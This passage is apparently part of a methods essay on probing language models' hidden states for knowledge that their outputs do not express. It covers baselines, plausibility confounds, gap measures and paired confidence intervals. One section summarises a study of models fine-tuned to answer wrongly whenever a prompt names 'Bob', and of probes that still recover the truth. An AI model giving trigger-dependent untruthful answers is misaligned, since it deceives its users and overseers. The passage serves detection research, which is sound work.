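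Even before the model began its answer, a predictor using four features of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new problems. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the usual experiment can't show that hidden states are informative in this setting, but they don't claim that the states are uninformative. The result depends on how models fail. Visible features would be less predictive for a stronger model that writes fluent, complete but wrong answers. They also offer less information in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, where the answers are short names rather than written conclusions.

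Even when an answer is supplied, the answer alone can reveal whether it is correct. In the logic test where the 0.6-billion-parameter model judged conclusions, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe on the hidden states for the conclusion alone. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without the premises, so an ideal test would give an AUC of 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. With premises taken from a different problem, it was 0.828. A little over two thirds of the original probe's advantage over chance was therefore available from the conclusions alone.

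Most of the false conclusions were negations of true ones, and negated sentences often sound less plausible. On negations, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. On role swaps, where the false conclusion exchanges two parties but keeps the same words, it gave only 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. So the probe does detect whether conclusions follow from premises, but the headline figure also reflects plausibility. The maze task avoids this problem because a position alone doesn't reveal whether it is false.

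Plausibility may also affect the gap of 0.076 between the probe and the YES–NO margin. The probe could learn from labelled examples that negated conclusions tend to be false, while the margin used no labelled examples. Computing the gap only on the 73 false conclusions that reuse the words of the true one would test this, although the interval would be wide with so few items.

Some probes clearly beat such baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether hidden states reveal what capabilities a user's request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property in 79% of the requests. A classifier that counts word sequences and one that uses sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model) each identified it in about 62%. These baselines don't depend on the model under test, so the same baseline results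 can be used for every model in the comparison.

Text can also leak an answer before the line that formally gives it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether hidden states predict that a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. An earlier version of the test used everything before the final answer line. In an audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been judging a stated conclusion instead of predicting whether the answer would be correct. The replacement test uses only the first 48 tokens of answers that haven't stated a conclusion by then. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities, but a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe.

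That study also fits one predictor on the visible features, one on the hidden states and one on both, and reports how much the hidden states add. On grade-school maths problems, length and token confidence gave an AUC of 0.731, hidden states gave 0.745, and the two together gave 0.797. The gain from 0.731 to 0.797 shows that the hidden states hold information the visible features lack, even though the two separate scores are close. Such a gain is only convincing if the list of visible features is thorough. On one set of logic questions, hidden states added 0.095 to the score from the visible features, but only 0.032, with an interval that included zero, once those features included proof depth and prompt length.

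### Another model's hidden states

A probe on a different language model's hidden states is a stronger baseline than ten features, because that model also encodes general information about language. If this probe predicts the label equally well, the signal is not specific to the model under test.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) studies how to detect answers that contain claims a supplied document doesn't support. Linear probes on four "observer" models, which only read the finished answers, had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The probes didn't need hidden states from when the answers were written, because the document and the answer contain the evidence. Asking the same observers in a prompt whether an answer was unsupported gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The gap between internal and external scores is large, but the comparison is between trained probes and a prompt that had no training, and the task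 concerns text in front of the model, not stored facts.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) apply this baseline to a model's information about its own correctness. They recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B correctly answered questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets. They then trained linear probes to predict that result from the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. For each target model, they compared a probe on its own hidden states with probes on the other models' states and on those of an embedding model of similar size.

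On the full test sets, a model's own states were not reliably better than other models' states at predicting its success. In mathematics, the other models' states did as well for all three target models, and on factual questions they did as well for two of the three. Gemma was the exception, but its states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general rather than having special access to its own knowledge.

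The researchers suspected that the models' similarity was hiding an advantage of probing a model's own states. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success also predicts Llama's well. The researchers therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUC of the probe on a model's own states minus that of the best probe on another language model, as a range across the three factual datasets. The results come from an additional run that included the larger Qwen3-32B.

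| Target model | All factual questions | Questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to +0.022 |

Where the models disagreed, there was a small advantage. With the original three models, it was significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth. There was still no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues infer that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, while other models can also detect how difficult a maths problem is.

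The evidence that this advantage exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Suppose a probe on Gemma perfectly detected only whether Gemma will be right. With 80% agreement between the models, it would be right about Llama 80% of the time overall and 0% of the time on the questions where the two disagree. Selecting those questions therefore makes the shared signal mislead the other model's probe. If neither model's states held private information, the selection should hurt both probes about equally, so a consistent difference is still evidence. But the size of that difference overstates how much a researcher would gain from a model's own states on ordinary questions, where the gain was close to nothing.

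The labels raise a smaller doubt. On the factual datasets, an answer counted as correct only if it contained an exact match for one of the accepted names, ignoring capitalization. A model's internal states may help predict how it will phrase an answer, and some of the advantage could come from predicting the phrasing.

These probes predict whether a model will succeed, which varies between models, whereas the probe of Gekhman and colleagues predicts whether a candidate answer is true, which does not depend on the model. Gekhman and colleagues could run the same baseline by training a probe on Mistral's hidden states and using it to rank Llama's candidates. The labels already exist, so this would take one more pass through a model for each answer.

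### When the baseline knows the facts

If Mistral's probe ranked Llama's candidates as well as Llama's own probe did, Llama could still have the knowledge, because Mistral may have learned the same facts from the same kinds of text. Any strong text-only baseline has this problem. An embedding model or a fine-tuned language model may have learned that Volvo Buses makes the B58, so a tie with the probe could mean that both the baseline and the probed model store the fact. Beating such a baseline is good evidence of knowledge inside the model, but a probe can fail to beat it even when the model has the knowledge.

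Beating a weak baseline, such as a word count, shows that a model understands language but may not show that it knows the fact being tested. In the logic test, a count of words shared between the conclusion and premises had an AUC of 0.759, and a probe on a separate text encoder had 0.642. The probe on the language model's states that was given only the conclusion beat both with 0.817, although it can't have been checking any logic. It did better because those states capture plausibility more fully than word counts do.

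Taking information away from the probe avoids the problem of a baseline that has its own knowledge of the facts. For the Volvo question, one could replace "Volvo B58" with a blank, train a new probe on questions blanked in the same way, and compute K. Any K above 0.5 would come from the answers themselves, for example from how famous the companies are, rather than from knowing who makes the B58. One could also follow the maze design by using the correct answers to other manufacturer questions as the wrong candidates. A company's name alone would then reveal nothing about whether it is correct, but most of the wrong candidates would be easy to rule out. Sampling candidates from the model was meant to avoid this problem.

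A text-only baseline also changes how to interpret the gap between internal and external scores. In an invented example, the best external score has a K of 0.60, a text-only predictor trained on the probe's labels has 0.68, and the probe has 0.75. The hidden-knowledge gap is still 0.15, because the text-only predictor doesn't measure what the model expresses. If the probe uses clues in the text no better than the text-only predictor does, at least 0.07 of the gap comes from the model's knowledge. The other 0.08 could come from textual clues or from facts that the predictor also encodes. Running the blanked-question control on both the probe and the predictor would help distinguish these.

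## Absolute, relative and chance-corrected gaps

In the last example, the best external score has a K of 0.60 and the probe has 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. A researcher could also describe this gap as a 25% improvement, as a 150% improvement on the external score's margin above guessing, or as 38% of the distance from the external score to a perfect one. All of these are correct, but they would give readers very different ideas of how much the model knows but doesn't express.

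### Four measures of one gap

Let I be the internal score's result, E the external score's result and c the chance level, which is 0.5 for K and AUC. The four measures are:

gap in points = I − E

relative gap = (I − E) ÷ E

chance-corrected gap = (I − E) ÷ (E − c)

share of room closed = (I − E) ÷ (1 − E)

Here are two invented models, with results in K or AUC.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
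| External result | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Internal result | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gap in points | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Relative gap | 40% | 17.5% |
| Chance-corrected gap | 240% | 47% |
| Share of room closed | 60% | 70% |

Model A has the larger gap on the first three measures and the smaller one on the last. Of every 100 correct–incorrect pairs, A's external score misorders 40 on average and its internal score 16, compared with 20 and 6 for B. The reduction in misordered pairs is larger for A in absolute terms (24 versus 14) but smaller as a share of the external score's errors (60% versus 70%).

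The external score E limits the relative gap. Since the internal score I can't exceed 1, the relative gap can't exceed (1 − E)/E, which is 67% for A and 25% for B. A model with an external K of 0.95 can have a relative gap of at most about 5%, whatever its hidden states contain. Ranking models by relative gap therefore tends to put those with the weakest output scores first.

The relative gap also depends on where the scale starts. Rescaling K as 2K − 1 makes guessing score 0, while a perfect ranking still scores 1. Model A's two scores become 0.20 and 0.68. Its gap doubles to 0.48 points, and its relative gap becomes 240%, the same as the chance-corrected gap on the original scale. The share of room closed is 60% on both scales because it depends only on the distances to a perfect score.

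That doesn't make it the best measure. Education researchers use the same formula, called normalised gain, to compare test scores before and after a course. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) explains that it was meant to be fair to classes that start with high scores and have little left to gain, but argues that it is biased in their favour. The alternative, Cohen's d, divides a gain by the standard deviation of the scores.

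Something similar is possible for AUC. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow the bell curves used earlier, each AUC corresponds to a distance between the centres of the two curves. This distance grows by 1.05 standard deviations for model A (from 0.36 to 1.41) and by 1.01 for model B (from 1.19 to 2.20), so the two gaps are nearly equal on this fifth measure.

### A gap that shrinks with scale

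The choice of measure changes the conclusion about size in the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, as these gaps in AUC between the probe and the YES–NO margin show:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Relative gap | 8.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Chance-corrected gap | 20% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Share of room closed | 67% | 48% | 40% |

From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the gap between the probe and the margin falls by about nine tenths in AUC points, but it falls by only about two fifths as a share of the room left above the margin. That room shrinks from 0.113 to 0.020 as the margin's AUC rises from 0.887 to 0.980. The gap in points matters for deciding whether to build a probe for the 8-billion model, since the probe corrects fewer than one pair in a hundred, while the share might matter more for studying why the output still makes mistakes,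 since the hidden states could fix about 40% of the misordered pairs.

The 40% share of room is much less certain than the 0.008 gap. The published interval for the gap at 8 billion parameters runs from 0.0001 to 0.0189. Dividing both ends by 0.020 gives a share of room between about 0% and 95%. The same calculation gives 50% to 85% at 0.6 billion parameters. The second range lies inside the first, so the share of room may not have fallen at all. The intervals for the gap in points don't overlap, since the one at 0.6 billion parameters runs from 0.057 to 0.096.

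### Percentages of a low accuracy

When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's sampled answers, average accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. They describe this as a 12% improvement, which is the relative gain. The absolute gain is 2.5 percentage points, or 25 more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

The upper limit here is the perfect selector's score of 44.3%, not 100%. The probe covered 2.5 of the 23.1 percentage points between greedy decoding and that limit, or 11%. The same calculation gives 15% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 4% for Gemma.

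Adding the gold answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The published improvement is 52.7%, but calculating it from the two averages gives (32.0 − 21.2)/21.2 = 50.9%. The figures differ because the published one divides before averaging.

| Model | Greedy | Probe, gold answer added | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1% | 34.5% | 12.4 | 56.1% |
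| Mistral 7B | 18.8% | 33.9% | 15.1 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7% | 27.6% | 4.9 | 21.6% |
| Average | 21.2% | 32.0% | 10.8 | 52.7% or 50.9% |

The published number is the average of the three percentages in the last column, so Mistral's 80.3% counts as much as each of the others. Dividing the average gain by the average greedy accuracy would weight each percentage by the model's greedy accuracy, so Mistral would count least because its accuracy is the lowest. The two results are close here because the three greedy accuracies are close. They differ more for models A and B, where the average of the chance-corrected gaps is 143%, but the average gap divided by the average distance above chance is 0.19/0.20, or 95%.

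Gekhman and colleagues describe the gain that depends on the added gold answers as an "additional 40%". This figure is the difference between gains of 52.7% and 12.1%, both relative to greedy accuracy. Relative to the probe's 23.7%, the increase to 32.0% is 35%. The study also reports an average relative gap of 40% in K, which is a different quantity.

### Gap recovered

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, report that their best probe recovers 89% of a gap, but this gap is unlike any of the denominators above. They fine-tuned each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. For sums, for example, the error was to accept a result whose first digit was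 one too high.

They then trained probes on Alice's prompts with correct labels and tested them on Bob's prompts. A probe that had learned to detect what the model was about to say would repeat Bob's errors, while one that had learned to detect the truth would not. The measure is

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong labels on Bob's prompts, which stands in for the model's untruthful output. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels on Alice's prompts, where the model answers truthfully. Both probes use the last layer. Mallen and colleagues preferred probes to the models' own answers because fine-tuning may not have fully taught the models to separate the two names, though they say the results are similar in practice.

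Averaged over models and question sets, the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.89, so recovering 89% of the gap means an AUC of about 0.85. That is 0.32 above the floor, or 68% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The share is higher when measured against the ceiling because the model isn't perfect with Alice's prompts either. The 89% means that the probe works nearly as well when the model is trained to be wrong as a probe does when the model is truthful. It doesn't mean that the probe is right 89% of the time, or that the model hides 89% of what it knows.

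When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best probe recovered 75% of the gap.

This measure needs a truthful reference. Mallen and colleagues have one because they created the untruthful behaviour themselves. In the Volvo example, nobody knows how well Gemma would rank the manufacturers if it expressed everything it knew, so the formula has no known ceiling. Using 1 as the ceiling turns the gap recovered into the share of room closed, with the external result as the floor.

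The result also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. On the hard questions about who wrote a book, both are 0.64 after rounding. Different probes recover 66%, 538% and −2,380% of this gap, although the underlying AUCs needn't differ much. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUCs over models and question sets before they subtract and divide. For their best probe, averaging the 11 results in their table would give 27% instead of 75%, because two question sets with almost no gap contribute −103% and −276%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also averages accuracies before dividing when it applies a version of this measure to groups of models.

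### How certain a gap is

Because a matched comparison uses the same questions for both scores, researchers can compute a difference for each question and then measure how much those differences vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models, and the same formula applies to two scores from one model:

SE(gap) = √(SE(I)² + SE(E)² − 2 · r · SE(I) · SE(E))

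SE is the standard error, which estimates how much a result would typically vary with new questions, and r is the correlation between the two scores' results on the same questions. If both standard errors are 0.02, the standard error of the gap is 0.028 when r is 0 and 0.014 when r is 0.75. Testing both scores on the same questions helps because many questions are easy for both or hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller in this way.

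The significance of Gemma's result in the answer-selection test depends on pairing. The probe scored one point higher than greedy decoding on 1,735 questions, a net gain of about 17 questions. With an unpaired standard error of about 1.4 points, that gain would look like noise. Gekhman and colleagues found it significant at the 5% level using the same kind of paired t-test as in their main experiment, this time over 200 groups of questions from all four relations. A net gain of 17 questions reaches significance only if there are no more than about 80 questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong.

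That test compares the probe only with greedy decoding. The study reports no test of the probe's half-point lead over picking the sample with the highest P(a|q). For Gemma, that lead is about nine questions.

The unit of analysis also matters. Suppose a researcher scores 40 conclusions from each of 30 proof structures, 1,200 in total. If the results within a structure are correlated at only 0.05, the true standard error is about 1.7 times what a calculation with 1,200 independent items would give. The general formula for groups of m items with correlation ρ is

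true SE ≈ simple SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *evalci* (2026) provides software for such calculations, including paired differences and groups of related items.

Villuri and colleagues avoided the problem by resampling whole structures. They drew 30 structures at random with replacement, kept every item from each one, and computed the difference in AUC between the probe and the margin on those items. They did this 2,000 times to get the intervals. For K, the equivalent is to resample whole questions with all their candidate answers. If a study also averages K over paraphrases, all paraphrases of a question must be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason,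 and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

Resampling only the test questions leaves out the variation from training the probe. A probe trained on a different 2,000 questions would score slightly differently, and the confidence interval includes this variation only if the researcher also retrains the probe on resampled training data.

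### Ratios with a small denominator

Ratios add another difficulty because the denominator is itself an estimate. Suppose the internal and external results of models A and B all have a standard error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5. The 95% intervals are then roughly:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.28) | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) |
| Relative gap | 40% (32% to 49%) | 17.5% (12% to 23%) |
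| Chance-corrected gap | 240% (153% to 432%) | 47% (31% to 66%) |
| Share of room closed | 60% (51% to 69%) | 70% (53% to 89%) |

Model A's chance-corrected gap is very uncertain because its denominator is only 0.10. If the true external score is 0.57 instead of 0.60, the denominator falls to 0.07 and the ratio rises sharply. The share of room closed is instead unstable near a perfect score, which is why model B's interval for this measure is wider than A's. The two intervals overlap, so these results wouldn't show that B closes more of its room than A.

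The intervals for the ratios come from Fieller's theorem, which finds the values of the ratio that are compatible with the data, allowing for uncertainty in both the numerator and the denominator. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) recommends this method over several common shortcuts, which can give intervals that are much too narrow. If the denominator isn't significantly different from zero, the interval has no upper limit. With a standard error of 0.02, this would happen to the chance-corrected gap if the external score were 0.53. An interval with no upper limit is accurate here, because the ratio has no stable denominator when the external score may be no better than guessing.

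The usual approximation, the delta method, always gives a finite interval and can therefore be wrong in this situation. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that the delta method's intervals can contain the true value less often than they should, even in fairly large samples. According to Franz, ordinary resampling of the ratio has a similar limitation because it also always gives a finite interval. He adds that reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite makes the stated confidence level unreliable. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

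Chance correction can produce misleading values, as in the two TruthfulQA results from Cho and colleagues. In one, the absolute gap is 0.45 points but the chance-corrected gap is about −2,000%, because P(True) scored 0.477, below chance, which makes the denominator −0.023. In the other, the absolute gap is 0.30 points and the chance-corrected gap is 214%.

### Significant and large

A gap is statistically significant when chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. This depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap, so even a tiny gap becomes significant with enough questions. At 8 billion parameters, Villuri and colleagues found a gap of 0.008, which is just significant because 2.5% of their resamples gave a gap of zero or less. They call the gap small, and even the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.019, is small.

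It helps to decide how large a gap would matter before seeing the interval, because choosing the limit afterwards would make the test meaningless. If a researcher had decided that a gap below 0.02 in AUC makes no practical difference, the whole interval would fall below that limit, and the result would be evidence that the gap is real but negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits fixed in advance to test whether two results are close enough to count as equivalent.

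### What to report

The most useful numbers to publish are the internal result, the external result and the chance level. A reader can calculate every measure in this section from these three, but usually can't recover them from a single measure. From Gemma's average relative gap of 57%, for example, a reader can work out that the best external K was at most 0.64 for at least one of the four relations, but not how high the probe's K was.

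A gap in points has the same problem when reported alone. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two external measures of grammatical knowledge, one based on the probabilities a model gives to sentences and one on its answers to questions about them. For Google's Gemma 3 models in the languages with the most training data, the gap falls from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. If answers at 27 billion parameters are 90% accurate, a gap of 0.070 is 70% of the possible improvement in accuracy, but if they are 60% accurate, it is 17.5%.

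Papers should report the gap in points first, with an interval from a paired analysis, because it has no unstable denominator and converts directly into pairs or questions. They can then add one ratio and should explain why they chose it. The share of room closed suits a question about how many of the output's errors the hidden states could correct, as long as the external result isn't too close to 1. The chance-corrected gap is reliable only when the external result is well above chance. A plain relative gap is easy to understand for accuracy in free answering, where guessing gives almost nothing, but for K or AUC it counts the 0.5 expected from guessing as knowledge.

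*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for publishing clinical trials, similarly recommends reporting both the absolute and the relative effect for binary outcomes. Relative effects tend to carry over better to groups with a different starting risk, but on their own they can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8 to 20% of trials reported both effects.

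A report covering several models should give each model's results before any average, and should compute ratios from averaged scores unless there is a reason to weight each model equally. A complete entry for the smallest model in the logic test would list a margin AUC of 0.887, a probe AUC of 0.964, a chance level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096, from resampling 30 proof structures), which is 67% of the distance from the margin AUC to a perfect score of 1.
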